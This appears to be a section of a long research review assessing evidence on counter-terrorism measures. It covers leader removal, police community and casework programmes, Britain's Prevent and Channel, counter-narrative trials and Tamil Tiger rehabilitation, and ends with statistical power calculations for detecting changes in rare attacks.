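Studies that compare successful and failed attempts to remove leaders have the better design, but not all of their estimates are more reliable. Johnston's finding that campaigns end sooner when leaders are removed is the most stable result, though it could partly reflect governments that were already winning. The evidence is too sensitive to researchers' choices to show whether removing leaders usually increases or reduces the number of attacks.

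### Where the method can be used

Rigterink's main analysis includes only 15 hits on leaders, drawn from more than 400 American drone strikes in Pakistan. With so few hits, a statistical test can easily fail to detect important differences between hits and misses. By the lower estimates, for example, the average miss killed about 13 people and the average hit killed fewer than 6, but the difference was not statistically significant.

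The method also needs frequent attacks. The campaigns Johnston studied averaged 16 attacks a year. In a country with one attack every two years, most six-month periods would have none, whether or not the police had caught a leader. Some of the attackers there might have no leader, and Price excluded people who acted alone. Johnston's measure of success, a government winning its war, would also have no clear equivalent there.

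It is uncertain how far the results apply even among insurgencies. Johnston's data included only ten removals of Islamist leaders, and he warned against extending his findings to Islamist insurgencies after 2001. The political and military conditions that produce plentiful data may also change what happens when a leader dies. For example, an army fighting a civil war can attack a disorganised group at once, while a police force may have to wait for evidence.

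Rigterink could follow the effects for six to fifteen months, which is too short to see whether a campaign of strikes eventually wears a group down. Her comparison of hits with misses also leaves out the effect of the drones' presence, because both have it in common. Leaders in the tribal areas stopped using phones and avoided meetings for fear of being found, whether the last strike had hit or missed. The comparison therefore can't show how much violence there would have been without any drone campaign.

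## Community and casework programmes against radicalisation

Governments also try to prevent terrorism by working with people who have not attacked anyone and mostly never would. In community programmes, police officers hold public meetings, run sports sessions and work with mosques, schools and charities. They hope that people who trust the police and feel they belong will be harder to recruit. In casework programmes, professionals work with one person at a time, often someone a teacher or relative has reported as at risk.

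Attacks by programme participants would be so rare that evaluators usually have to use surrogate outcomes. Four Campbell reviews published between 2020 and 2025 looked for rigorous evaluations of these programmes and together found two that measured radicalisation or a closely related outcome.

### Police work with communities

Police forces have tried many ways of building trust. In Australia, officers and a football club ran sport, mentoring and workshops for young Muslims. In the Amhara region of Ethiopia, police organised watch patrols, settled minor disputes and supported literacy training. Mazerolle, Eggins and colleagues (2020), in *Police programmes that seek to increase community connectedness*, looked for evidence that such work reduces violent extremism. They found 2,273 records, checked 1,057 against their full criteria and included one study.

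They also describe 29 near misses. Twenty-four of these had no original evaluation of effects. Three had designs that were too weak. For example, a test of a course called Being Muslim Being Scottish compared participants before and after the course but had no comparison group. The other two measured the wrong outcome. One of them, from Turkey, examined whether family visits, sporting events and similar activities made citizens see the police as fairer and more legitimate. It was a reasonable test of whether the activities build trust, but it did not test whether trust keeps people out of extremist groups.

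The one eligible study, by Williams, Horgan and Evans, evaluated a programme in Montgomery County, Maryland, in 2015. The World Organisation for Resource Development Education (WORDE), a Muslim-led charity, ran the programme, which included town hall meetings, a network through which police and social services could refer people at risk, and volunteering such as art projects and help for homeless people.

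The evaluators surveyed 133 WORDE participants and 58 people who volunteered elsewhere. Everyone rated statements about how they felt when volunteering, on a scale from 1 to 7. Mazerolle and colleagues considered nine of the statements relevant to deradicalisation. The table gives the difference between the two groups' average answers, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. If the standard deviation is one point, a difference of 0.47 is about half a point. Positive numbers favour WORDE.

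| Statement (paraphrased) | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Not under peer pressure | 0.88 | 0.56 to 1.20 |
| Made welcome | 0.47 | 0.15 to 0.78 |
| Accepted by the others | 0.44 | 0.13 to 0.75 |
| Confident about talking to people | 0.44 | 0.13 to 0.75 |
| Learning about other cultures | 0.25 | −0.06 to 0.56 |
| Working as a team | 0.24 | −0.07 to 0.55 |
| Making friends who stay in touch afterwards | 0.21 | −0.10 to 0.52 |
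| Belonging to something larger | 0.11 | −0.20 to 0.42 |
| Making friends of other races | −0.51 | −0.82 to −0.19 |

The reviewers write in their summary that six of the nine intervals include zero, but in their table only four do. The table is probably right, because the intervals are about as wide as expected with groups of 133 and 58. Williams and colleagues had reported no statistically significant differences, and it isn't clear how they reached that result.

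The difference for peer pressure, at least, is too large to be due to chance, but the design can't show that WORDE caused it. The evaluators surveyed people only once, after participants had joined, so the groups may have differed before the programme. They also wrote the questions after interviewing WORDE participants, which could have biased the survey towards things the programme was already known to do well. And they may not have checked whether people in the comparison group had also taken part in WORDE.

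The evaluators said they had matched the groups on age, race, religion and education, but 92% of the WORDE group was white, compared with 58% of the comparison group. That difference alone could affect how people answer a question about making friends of other races. The reviewers judged the study to be at serious risk of bias.

Even a perfect version of this survey would provide little evidence about terrorism, because the participants were civically engaged volunteers and the evaluators did not describe either group as at risk of radicalisation. These people were probably very hard to recruit already, although feeling welcome at an art project may make someone harder to recruit. It is also unclear how many of them had taken part in the activities involving the police, which were the subject of the review.

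### Police work with other agencies

A year later, much the same team published a review of programmes in which the police work with at least one other organisation. Mazerolle, Cherney and colleagues (2021), in *Multiagency programs with police as a partner for reducing radicalisation to violence*, found 7,384 records and five eligible studies of effects. Only one of the five, again the WORDE study, measured anything related to radicalisation.

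The other four were surveys, mainly of American police, about how well agencies cooperate. In one, departments that followed national counterterrorism guidelines more closely also reported closer relationships with the FBI and other agencies. In another, Texas police chiefs whose departments had received homeland security grants were no more likely than other chiefs to report new security initiatives.

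These studies are only loosely evaluations of programmes. The reviewers counted a grant as a "multiagency intervention" because it made the police partners of the agency that funded it. In the original studies, the researchers had not set out to evaluate the grants and guidelines, but included them among several variables in a statistical model. In the Texas survey, even rewriting a department's mission statement counted as cooperation.

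The number of eligible studies rose from one to five between the two reviews without adding any new evidence on radicalisation. Good cooperation between agencies could help a programme work, since a school may know things about a teenager that the police don't, but agencies can also cooperate well on a programme that has no effect.

### Casework

Casework is meant to suit the individual, because people get involved in extremism for very different reasons. *Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence* (Lewis, Marsden and colleagues, 2024) divides it into stages. Staff identify a possible client, assess the person's risks and needs, and write a plan. They then provide support, which might be a mentor, therapy, religious guidance or help finding a flat. They monitor progress and eventually close the case, ideally after handing the person over to ordinary services.

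Reviewers searched in seven languages for studies published since 2000. They found 47 on how staff carry out casework, but none that met their standard for showing whether it works.

Of the 47 studies, 26 examined how staff assess clients, but only five examined how they plan a case. It is therefore unclear whether assessments influence the plan, or whether the plan influences the help a client gets. If either influence is missing, the argument for tailored support is much weaker. Staff also used assessment tools inconsistently and disagreed about how to interpret changes in a client.

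Lewis and colleagues also looked at research on other kinds of violence, where better evidence might exist. They found one review of mentoring and one of multisystemic therapy, an intensive treatment that involves a young person's family and school. Both had mixed results, so researchers can't simply rely on evidence from work with gangs or young offenders to show that casework against extremism is effective.

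### Young people and the Kolbe study

In *Non‐Criminal Justice Interventions for Countering Cognitive and Behavioural Radicalisation Amongst Children*, published in December 2025, Lewis, Marsden and other colleagues then reviewed programmes outside prison and probation for people aged 19 or younger who were radicalised or at risk of it. They found only one eligible evaluation of effectiveness, by Kolbe in 2019.

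Kolbe studied at-risk young people in an unnamed East African city. All attended a group programme, and some also received individual support at home. Kolbe measured whether they joined a violent extremist group, an outcome much closer to terrorism than anything in the WORDE survey.

The reviewers report an odds ratio of 0.181, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.037 to 0.896. The odds of an event are the number of people to whom it happens divided by the number to whom it doesn't. The published statistics match a study in which 2 of 60 young people with home support joined a group, compared with 8 of 50 without it:

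odds with home support = 2 / 58 ≈ 0.034

odds without home support = 8 / 42 ≈ 0.190

odds ratio = 0.034 / 0.190 ≈ 0.18

About 3% of participants with home support joined a violent group, compared with 16% of those without it. (The review gives the size of the second group as 53, so the outcome may be missing for three people.) If home support caused the difference, it kept roughly one in eight participants out of a violent group, which would be a remarkable result for social work.

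But the result rests on about ten people who joined. The confidence interval runs from a 10% to a 96% reduction in the odds, so the true effect could be fairly small or very large. If one more person with home support had joined, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant by the same test (p would have been about 0.055 instead of 0.021).

The interval also accounts only for chance. The young people weren't assigned at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. Families that let a social worker into their home might, for example, already have been watching their children more closely. The reviewers rated this study, too, as having a serious risk of bias. With no other eligible study, they concluded that the evidence was insufficient to judge whether such programmes work.

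Kolbe's comparison also can't show whether the group programme did any good, because everyone attended it. At best, the study is evidence that home support adds some benefit to the group programme.

### Why other reviews find dozens of evaluations

More evaluations of these programmes exist than someone who reads only the Campbell reviews might think. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Review on the Outcomes of Primary and Secondary Prevention Programs*, found 33 published between 2009 and 2019, and another review, by Charkawi and colleagues, counted 74.

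Much of the difference comes from what a review accepts as an evaluation. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues included any study that evaluated a programme with original data, even if the data came only from interviews. They also covered primary prevention, such as lessons for whole classes, which the 2025 review left out. The Campbell reviews show how much the criteria matter, because three of them also counted studies under looser rules:

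| Campbell review | Studies under looser rules | Eligible studies of effects | Effect studies that measured radicalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police and communities (2020) | Not counted | 1 | 1 (WORDE) |
| Police and other agencies (2021) | 181 | 5 | 1 (WORDE) |
| Casework (2024) | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| Young people (2025) | 29 | 1 | 1 (Kolbe) |

Less rigorous studies can still be useful. Interviews with twenty participants could reveal that mentors kept cancelling meetings, or that pupils felt their school had singled them out for being Muslim. An official would want to know about either problem, and a randomised trial that measured only attitudes might miss both. But the interviews can't show how many participants would have joined an extremist group without the programme. People who completed the programme are also easier to find for an interview than people who left because they disliked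 it.

Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues reviewed 33 studies and found that harmful effects came mostly from programmes that focused on surveillance or on particular ethnic or religious groups. Favourable results came from programmes that tried to strengthen factors thought to protect people from radicalisation. This pattern is plausible and worth testing, but many of the studies had weak designs, small or biased samples, or conflicts of interest, and studies that share a weakness can all be wrong in the same direction.

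### What an empty review leaves open

When a review finds no eligible studies, the programmes it covers could be working well, doing nothing or doing harm. According to the 2025 review, readers should not conclude that current programmes are ineffective, or that arresting young people would work better. This is fair, because a mentor who helps an isolated teenager find friends and a job may well make violence less likely, even if nobody has measured the effect.

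People who run programmes sometimes use the same point to defend carrying on as before. That is reasonable only if the worst a programme can do is waste money, and without an outcome evaluation nobody can be sure of that. A teenager whom the police wrongly treat as a potential terrorist may become more resentful. Mazerolle and colleagues cite research in which police used community work to gather intelligence instead of addressing Muslim residents' concerns. Partnerships can also go wrong if each agency assumes that another is handling a case.

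Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues found that many evaluations had not checked for negative outcomes. The absence of reported harm in those evaluations is therefore weak evidence that the programmes are safe.

### What practitioners count as success

Programmes could still learn something by recording what happens to each client, but staff don't agree on what to record. For *Why do we not have successful deradicalisation programmes*, Maiberg (2026) interviewed 12 people in Europe and North America who help others leave extremism. Half used no standardised tools to measure their impact.

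Two interviewees counted it as a success if a client came to the programme and stayed. Others wanted to see a stable life and a break with extremist thinking and behaviour. One accepted that a client might keep the same views. Suppose that, of 100 clients, 90 stay in a programme, 60 leave their extremist group and 30 also give up its ideology. The programme could accurately report a success rate of 90%, 60% or 30%, depending on how it defined success.

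Failure was just as hard to define. One practitioner said that several young clients had gone to Syria in 2015, and counted these cases as failures. Another had a client who also went to Syria, but did not count the case as a failure because the parents had probably asked for help too late. That may have been true, but if staff can exclude a case after learning how it ended, the success rate will rise regardless of the programme's effect. Medical researchers avoid this problem by counting everyone assigned to a treatment, including those who were too ill for it to help.

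The methods varied as much as the definitions, even within a single organisation. Some mentors went bowling with clients or helped them move house. One former far-right extremist took clients to meet congregations at synagogues, and another practitioner ordered DNA tests to show clients that their ancestry was less "pure" than they believed. An evaluation of one of these organisations would average the effects of quite different methods, which could hide the effect of a good one.

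Maiberg proposes reserving the word "success" for clients who leave both the group and its ideology, and calling anything less "progress". A shared definition would make programmes easier to compare. However, this one would require staff to judge beliefs that clients have good reason to hide, and it still wouldn't show which clients would have left without the programme.

Her sample is small, and she recruited it through a European network, her own contacts and recommendations from interviewees. She thinks most of the practitioners she interviewed had good relations with researchers. If so, measurement may be even rarer among practitioners without such relations.

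### Prevent and Channel

Britain's Prevent programme, which began in 2003, is one of the largest and longest-running of its kind. It aims to stop people from becoming terrorists or supporting terrorism. Its casework programme, Channel, started as a pilot in 2007. Schools, hospitals and other public bodies have a legal duty to help prevent people from being drawn into terrorism, and anyone can refer a person to Prevent. Police officers sort the referrals and pass some to a panel chaired by the local authority. The panel can offer a mentor and other support, which the person may refuse.

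According to the Home Office's *Response to Lord Anderson's 'Lessons for Prevent' Report* (2026), police have assessed more than 66,000 referrals since 2015. Panels considered over 12,850 cases, and over 5,700 people agreed to receive help. In a November 2025 written statement, the UK Parliament's *Prevent Statistics 2025* (2025), the government credited Prevent with having "supported nearly 6,000 people to move away from a pathway to radicalisation". People who agreed to receive help did not necessarily move away from radicalisation, and neither figure shows what would have happened without Prevent.

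A set of Home Office slides included the claim that 90% of people who left Channel in 2022/23 did so with a lower risk of radicalisation. David Anderson, then the interim independent commissioner for Prevent, reports in *Lessons for Prevent* (2025) that the Home Office could not tell him where the number came from.

Even a well-documented figure of 90% would mean little without a comparison. *Risk of What and Why*, a study of 497 people accepted onto Channel between 2012 and 2014, notes that most of them would probably never have committed a violent terrorist act. Suppose that 2 in every 100 people who enter the programme would otherwise carry out an attack. Then 98% will remain peaceful if the programme has no effect, and 99% if it stops half of the would-be attackers. Either figure would look excellent to an official who had nothing to compare it with, even though the programme prevents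 attacks in only one of the two cases.

Anderson explains that Prevent's successes are unknowable in most cases, while its failures end up in the news. He nevertheless considers it "beyond dispute" that Channel can divert some people from terrorism. He notes that panels assess most people who leave as no longer a concern, and describes four cases that his team checked against official files or with the mentors. It would be surprising if Channel had never helped anyone. But the cases show only that people changed while they were in the programme, and by Anderson's own argument, it is usually impossible to know whether such people would have turned to terrorism without it.

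The best-known failures are also poor evidence about whether the mentoring works. Ali Harbi Ali's school referred him in 2014, and Channel accepted him. He met a mentor once, and the other meetings the police had commissioned never took place. In 2021 he murdered the MP David Amess. Axel Rudakubana's school referred him three times between 2019 and 2021, but police never passed his case to Channel. He killed three girls in Southport in 2024. Neither man received the support Channel was supposed to provide, so their cases are evidence of bad administration. Ali's case also shows that evaluations need long follow-up, because one that followed him for three years would have recorded no attack.

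Critics who claim that Prevent makes terrorism more likely face the same difficulty. In 2017 a UN special rapporteur said that Prevent was having the opposite of its intended effect by stigmatising and alienating parts of the population. To show that, a researcher would need to know how many people would have turned to terrorism without Prevent. Opinion polls don't measure this, though they do count against the idea that British Muslims overwhelmingly reject the programme. In research published in 2020, 56% of the British Muslims surveyed had not heard of Prevent, and 80% gave it full or qualified support after hearing a neutral description.

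RAND Europe, a research institute, studied 38 cases from Prevent's programme for people already involved in terrorism. It reported in 2023 that 39% had made progress towards rejecting extremist beliefs and 58% had improved in attitude or motivation. With so few cases, chance alone could easily have moved the first figure to 25% or 55%. The study also doesn't show how many people would have changed without the programme.

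More recently, nine local authorities tested monthly meetings about people who had left Prevent but might still be violent. Officials evaluated around 50 cases over 12 months and used the results to draw up minimum standards for handing people over to other services. The Home Office doesn't say whether the meetings reduced violence, and 50 cases would be far too few to find out.

The most important study is a national evaluation of Channel by the research company Ipsos and University College London. The researchers planned to use police data and case files, survey practitioners, and interview mentors, panels and people who had been through the programme. Problems with consent and with testing the questionnaires delayed the work. In July 2025, Anderson expected a preliminary report by the end of that year and a final one by the end of 2026. It is unclear whether either is public yet. His description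 doesn't mention a comparison group, and he did not expect the study to capture long-term effects. The evaluation may therefore explain how Channel works in practice without showing how much difference it makes.

Comparing participants with people who refuse help would be misleading, because those who refuse may be more committed to violence, or so uninvolved that they see no reason to accept. Withholding help at random from someone who seems dangerous would be hard to justify. But officials could adapt the comparison in Kolbe's study by giving everyone the usual support and choosing at random who also gets home visits or more hours with a mentor.

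A trial of extra help may be easier to defend when there isn't enough of it for everyone. Referrals to Prevent rose from 6,922 to 8,778 in the year to March 2025, and the Home Office's *Prevent programme factsheet 2026* (2026) describes the system as under pressure. The trial would probably have to measure something more common than attacks, such as new referrals or arrests. It would test the extra help, not Channel as a whole.

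## Counter-narrative and rehabilitation studies that measure attitudes

Researchers can measure anyone's attitudes with a questionnaire in a few minutes, which makes randomised trials practical even for programmes against radicalisation. One Campbell review found twelve such trials of counter-narratives alone. Their relevance to terrorism depends on how closely attitudes are linked to violence.

### What a counter-narrative is

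Extremist groups often recruit with a story in which their own people are under threat, an enemy is to blame and violence is the way out. *Counter-narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation* (Carthy, Doody and colleagues, 2020) defines a counter-narrative as an intervention that challenges such a story's justifications for violence. Under this definition, a counter-narrative doesn't have to be a story, so a list of arguments can count.

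They found 19 studies, which used four main techniques. Nine studies gave people examples that contradict a stereotype. In one, Israeli secondary school pupils learned about Poles who had helped Jews during the Holocaust. Four offered an alternative account of events. In Azerbaijan, for instance, people read different versions of the conflict with Armenia, including one called "Common Suffering".

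Five studies used persuasion, which in this review means absorbing people in a story or getting them to identify with a character so that they argue back less. In two of these, American students played a video game as the Palestinian president.

The last study tested inoculation, in which researchers warn people that someone is about to try to persuade them and give them counter-arguments in advance. Banas and Richards did this with American students before showing them 40 minutes of a film about the US government's supposed role in the attacks of September 2001.

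### What the trials found

Twelve of the 19 studies were randomised trials. Carthy and colleagues rated five of these as high quality and six as moderate. This evidence is much better than the evidence on casework.

The participants were less suitable. Twelve of the 19 studies took place at universities and two in secondary schools. Ten of the 19 were in North America, and the participants' average age was about 24. The review describes no sample drawn from extremist groups. Most of the narratives that researchers tried to counter expressed common prejudices, such as hostility to Hungarians in Romania. Only two studies, neither of them randomised, dealt explicitly with right-wing and Islamist extremism.

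The table gives the pooled results of the randomised trials in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean that people who received the counter-narrative had more favourable attitudes than the control group.

| Outcome | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes together (11 trials) | −0.38 | −0.52 to −0.23 |
| Seeing the other group as a danger ("realistic threat") | −0.60 | −1.05 to −0.15 |
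| Seeing it as a threat to one's values or interests ("symbolic threat") | +0.34 | −1.16 to 1.85 |
| Favouring one's own group or disliking the other | −0.39 | −0.52 to −0.25 |

A difference of −0.38 means the average person in the counter-narrative group scored better than about 65% of the control group. The effect is small but very unlikely to be due to chance. The seven studies without randomisation had a pooled effect of only −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.04). Four of the seven relied on persuasion, so the smaller effect may be due to the technique as much as to the lack of randomisation.

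Carthy and colleagues advise against persuasion, but only one randomised trial tested it. The estimated effect was 0.08, with an interval from −0.39 to 0.55, so persuasion could be about as effective as examples that contradict a stereotype (−0.40). The result for inoculation (−0.57) also comes from a single trial.

The estimate for symbolic threat depends heavily on one trial with apparently conflicting results. Riles and colleagues showed American students film and television clips of Muslims helping non-Muslims. Afterwards the students were much less inclined to keep their distance from Muslims (−2.55), but scored much higher on a measure of stigma (+1.68). The reviewers treat the second result as a harmful effect, but the question they quote was whether "most people would think less of a Muslim". The clips may have made students more aware of other people's prejudice without making them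 more prejudiced.

The reviewers classed three studies as measuring intent to act violently, the outcome closest to terrorism, and none found an effect. But the measures they describe asked about people's views, not whether they would commit violence. In the only randomised trial of the three, Saleem and colleagues asked Americans whether they supported military action in Muslim countries. Frischlich and colleagues, who ran the other two studies, asked people how far they agreed with ten extremist statements. Someone can support a war without intending to hurt anybody, so these results are weak evidence about intent.

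Later experiments on inoculation are more encouraging. *Government-Led Communication Campaigns for Reducing Violent Extremism* (Hassan, Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which inoculation reduced people's stated intention to support the group behind a piece of propaganda. That intention is closer to violence than a general dislike of foreigners, but it is still self-reported.

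### One trial from assignment to measurement

*Giving the Underdog a Leg Up* (Bruneau, Lane and Saleem, 2017) reports three of the twelve trials. These three tested whether Americans would think better of Palestinians after learning about nonviolent Palestinian protest.

One study randomly assigned people to watch one of three film trailers. The first was for *Budrus*, a documentary about Palestinians who resist without violence. The second was for a Palestinian-made film in which sympathetic characters oppose Israelis violently. The control group saw the trailer for *Chasing Ice*, which is about global warming. Because everyone watched a trailer, watching one can't explain a difference between the groups.

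The participants then rated their feelings towards Palestinians on a 100-point "feeling thermometer" and answered questions about how violent they thought Palestinians were. Across the three experiments, people who had seen the trailer about nonviolence consistently viewed Palestinians more favourably than the others did. The pooled difference from the control group was 0.39 standard deviations (0.26 to 0.53).

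This is good evidence that the trailer can change what American bystanders think of Palestinians. Treating it as evidence about preventing terrorism requires assuming that hostility towards a group leads to violence against it, and that the trailer would also work on someone hostile enough to attack. The second assumption is doubtful. Carthy and colleagues cite an experiment by Taber and Lodge in which people with existing views on gun control and affirmative action readily accepted arguments for their own side and argued against opposing ones.

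### Former Tamil Tigers

Webber, Chernikova and colleagues (2018), in *Deradicalizing Detained Terrorists*, studied former members of the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, or Tamil Tigers, an armed group that fought for a separate state in Sri Lanka until the army defeated it in May 2009. The government then put most of the surviving members through a rehabilitation programme, about 12,206 people in total according to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Combatting Violent Extremism and Terrorism in Asia and Europe*.

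The post-war rehabilitation programme for former combatants combined education, job training and psychological support. Sapan News' *What has a little known post war rehabilitation programme for former combatants* (2026) describes a former fighter called Kopiga, who learned first aid at an air force camp and studied for her school-leaving exams. She credits the programme with changing her attitude towards civilians and helping her find a decent job.

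Several of Webber's co-authors had already proposed a reason this might work. In *The Psychology of Radicalization and Deradicalization*, Kruglanski, Gelfand and colleagues argue that people turn to violent extremism partly because they want to feel significant. Work or education could meet the same need.

In their first study, Webber and colleagues surveyed detainees over time and found less extremism after a year. Pacific Standard's *Deradicalizing Terrorists Can Work* reports that extremism fell steadily among those who received the full programme. According to a McCain Institute summary, detainees also felt less insignificant afterwards, which was associated with less support for extremism and less nostalgia for their time in the Tigers. In the second study, former Tigers expressed less extremism than Tamils living in the community.

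Webber and colleagues call their study the first empirical assessment of a deradicalisation programme. It has a big advantage over the counter-narrative trials because it surveyed the people the programme was meant to change. But the researchers did not randomly assign detainees to rehabilitation, and there are other good explanations for the results.

The detainees had strong reasons to give the answers the government wanted. IRIN's *Sri Lanka*, a news report from three years after the war, says that former fighters had to complete the programme to receive an amnesty or else face terrorism charges. Someone in that position might well report moderate views whatever they believed. This could also explain why former Tigers seemed less extreme than other Tamils, who had less to lose by being frank.

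Researchers can partly check for pretence with implicit tests, which measure how quickly people associate two ideas and are harder to fake than survey answers. START's *Countering Jihadist Ideology among Detainees* describes such a test on members of the Islamist group Jemaah Islamiyah detained in the Philippines. Those who associated Islam with violence also reported more support for terrorism, so their answers were probably not all pretence. This result doesn't show that detainees in Sri Lanka were equally frank.

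The other explanation is the Tigers' defeat. An article in Sri Lanka's Daily FT, *Addressing psychological needs vital*, says the programme succeeded partly because fighting no longer seemed possible after 2009. XCEPT (2022), a research programme on conflict, considers the evidence of success good but warns that the approach may not work elsewhere, because it followed the Tigers' total military loss. If losing the war changed people's minds, extremism could have fallen over the year without any rehabilitation. Even a count of how many returned to violence would be hard to interpret, because the organisation they had fought for no longer had any forces in the country.

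Some Tamils reject the favourable account altogether. Ilankai Tamil Sangam's *Confronting the Truth about Sri Lanka's Post-war 'Rehabilitation' Program*, published on an advocacy site, argues that people suffered terribly in the programme and that it reinforced the grievances behind the war. A survey of detainees conducted with the authorities' permission is a poor way to test these claims.

### When an attitude can stand in for violence

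An attitude is a valid surrogate for violence only if people who hold it are more likely to become violent than people who don't, and if changing the attitude changes the amount of violence.

Attitudes can predict violence even if changing them doesn't prevent it. Suppose that young men join an armed group because their friends are in it, and adopt its beliefs afterwards. Their beliefs would then predict violence very well, but a course that changed those beliefs and left the friendships intact might not prevent any attacks. Arrests at airport checkpoints have a similar weakness as a surrogate measure, since catching more smugglers doesn't necessarily mean catching more attackers.

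An average can also mislead even when the attitude predicts violence perfectly. Suppose, in an invented example, that 10,000 pupils take a course and that ten of them would otherwise carry out an attack. A questionnaire measures support for political violence from 0 to 10. The ten would-be attackers score 9, and everyone else scores 3 on average. The course lowers the other pupils' scores by half a point and has no effect on the ten:

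average before = (9,990 × 3 + 10 × 9) / 10,000 ≈ 3.01

average after = (9,990 × 2.5 + 10 × 9) / 10,000 ≈ 2.51

If the standard deviation is 1.3 points, the improvement is 0.38 standard deviations, the same as the pooled effect in the counter-narrative trials, even though all ten attacks still happen.

Suppose a different course lowers the scores of the ten from 9 to 3, prevents every attack and changes nobody else. The average falls by only 0.006 points, and a trial would need about 750,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that change. An official who compared the two courses by average attitude would choose the first, even though it is useless.

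Evaluators can reduce this problem by studying people who are already at risk, and by reporting both the average score and how many people remain at the extreme end of the scale. Neither step would show whether changing the attitude prevents violence.

### Radical beliefs and radical acts

There are good reasons to think that people's beliefs about violence often don't match their actions. *Interventions to Prevent Cognitive and Behavioural Violent Radicalisation* (Valdebenito and Eisner, 2025) uses a model by the psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko that has two separate pyramids. One ranks opinions, from neutrality to justifying violence, and the other ranks actions, from lawful activity to violent attacks. People can be high on one pyramid and low on the other. Most people who justify violence never commit it, and some who commit it have no firm ideology.

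One example is the false story from 2016 that a pizzeria in Washington was imprisoning children. Moreira de Carvalho, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Interventions Targeting Misinformation, Disinformation and Malinformation*, describe how it spread on social media until a man drove from North Carolina to the pizzeria, searched it and opened fire. It would have been very difficult to identify him in advance by surveying people who believed the story.

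*Disengagement and reintegration as psychosocial capacity-building after violent extremism*, a 2026 study of former extremists in therapy, found that they had already given up their ideology when they started therapy but still struggled with their emotions and with trusting others. This suggests that a questionnaire about ideology leaves out a lot that matters for staying out of a group. The study was not designed to measure whether therapy works, and it doesn't show that these people were still dangerous.

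Attitudes may still matter, since people who believe that violence is justified are probably more likely to commit it, even if most never do. But direct evidence is scarce because researchers rarely have access to people who have committed terrorist offences. *Willingness to sacrifice among convicted Islamist terrorists versus violent gang members* (2022), which compared imprisoned terrorists with other inmates, notes that only a handful of studies had examined the causes of radical attitudes in actual terrorists. Most evidence about what makes people radical therefore comes from people who have never attacked anyone.

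### The case for measuring attitudes anyway

The best argument for measuring attitudes is that a trial large enough to measure an effect on violence is often impossible. In the invented school, a trial would need about 47,000 pupils in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a course had halved the number of attackers. At a more realistic rate of one attacker in 100,000, it would need about 4.7 million in each group. By contrast, a trial can detect a change in attitudes of 0.38 standard deviations with about 110 people in each group.

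Such a trial can still help rule out ineffective campaigns. If a campaign is supposed to reduce violence by changing attitudes, and a good trial finds that it doesn't change them, there is little reason to pay for it. A trial can also reveal a backlash before a government shows a film to millions of people. These trials are more useful than counts of clicks and shares, which Carthy and colleagues found were common in evaluations of counter-narratives and which don't show whether anyone changed their mind.

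Other fields also give some reason for optimism. Hassan and colleagues cite reviews of campaigns against drink-driving, drugs and smoking, which found some improvements in behaviour as well as in attitudes, but also some harmful effects. Smoking is common enough that researchers can check whether people who change their minds about it also stop, but nobody has been able to do the same for terrorism.

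Researchers can sometimes measure behaviour as well as attitudes. According to the Association for Psychological Science, an American programme in Iraq that combined religious deradicalisation with job training and other help involved 26,000 detainees and released more than 18,000. With groups that large, in a country at war, researchers could have counted how many were caught fighting again. They could also have randomly varied the help detainees received. The argument that attacks are too rare to count is much stronger for school lessons than for programmes like this one.

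Three planned Campbell reviews may improve the evidence. Valdebenito and Eisner plan to pool studies of programmes for people at risk of radicalisation or already involved, but will exclude counter-narratives. Hassan and colleagues plan to cover national government campaigns, such as the FBI's *Don't Be a Puppet*, with attitudes as an intermediate outcome and reduced violence as the final one. It is unclear whether either team has finished. The third review, by Moreira de Carvalho and colleagues, covers interventions against misinformation and was still at the planning stage in June 2026.

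Valdebenito and Eisner will separate beliefs from behaviour, which should make their results easier to interpret. But their list of behavioural outcomes includes volunteering and building social networks alongside arrests and terrorist acts. Their review could therefore count a programme as improving behaviour because it got more people to volunteer, even if there was no evidence that it prevented violence.

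## Why so few measures are rigorously evaluated

Terrorist attacks are rare in most countries, which is the most obvious reason governments seldom know whether a measure reduces them. A short calculation shows how serious this problem is and when it no longer justifies a lack of evaluation.

### How many attacks an evaluation needs

Chance alone can make a country's attack count differ between the years before a measure begins and the same number of years afterwards. If attacks follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that happen independently at a constant average rate, a country that averages two attacks a year will have none in about one year out of seven, and four or more about as often.

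Let μ be the expected number of attacks in the first period and r·μ the expected number in the second, so r is 0.5 if attacks halve. The square roots of the two counts are easiest to compare, because the square root of a Poisson count has a standard deviation of about 1/2 unless the average is very small. The difference between the two square roots then has a standard deviation of √(1/4 + 1/4) = √(1/2) and an expected size of √μ − √(r·μ) = √μ·(1 − √r).

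A two-sided test at the 5% level needs a difference of at least 1.96 standard deviations. For an 80% chance of passing the test, the expected difference has to be 0.84 standard deviations larger than that, or 2.80 in total:

√μ · (1 − √r) = 2.80 × √(1/2)

μ = 3.92 / (1 − √r)²

attacks halve (r = 0.5): μ = 3.92 / 0.0858 ≈ 46

attacks fall by a quarter (r = 0.75): μ = 3.92 / 0.01795 ≈ 218

To detect a halving, a country with two attacks a year needs 23 years of data before the measure begins, enough to expect 46 attacks, and another 23 years after. To detect a fall of a quarter, it needs 109 years on each side. The formulas in *Sample size calculations for skewed distributions* give almost the same answers, with 47 to 49 attacks for a halving and 220 or 221 for a fall of a quarter.

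The wait is much shorter where attacks are common:

| Attacks a year before the measure | Years needed on each side to detect a halving | Years needed to detect a fall of a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92 | 436 |
| 2 | 23 | 109 |
| 16 (the average campaign in Johnston's study of insurgencies) | 2.9 | 14 |
| 25 (American hijackings, 1968–72) | 1.8 | 9 |
| 84 (seven a month, as in Rigterink's study of drone strikes) | 0.5 | 2.6 |

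These figures are optimistic because real attacks come in waves. If the variance of the counts is twice their average instead of equal to it, an evaluation needs about twice as many attacks. The calculation also assumes that only the measure changes the rate, which is implausible over 46 years.

Combining data from several places helps because the formula depends on the number of attacks, not the number of years. Twenty-three similar countries with two attacks each would supply 46 attacks in one year. But they would all have to adopt much the same measure and count attacks in the same way.

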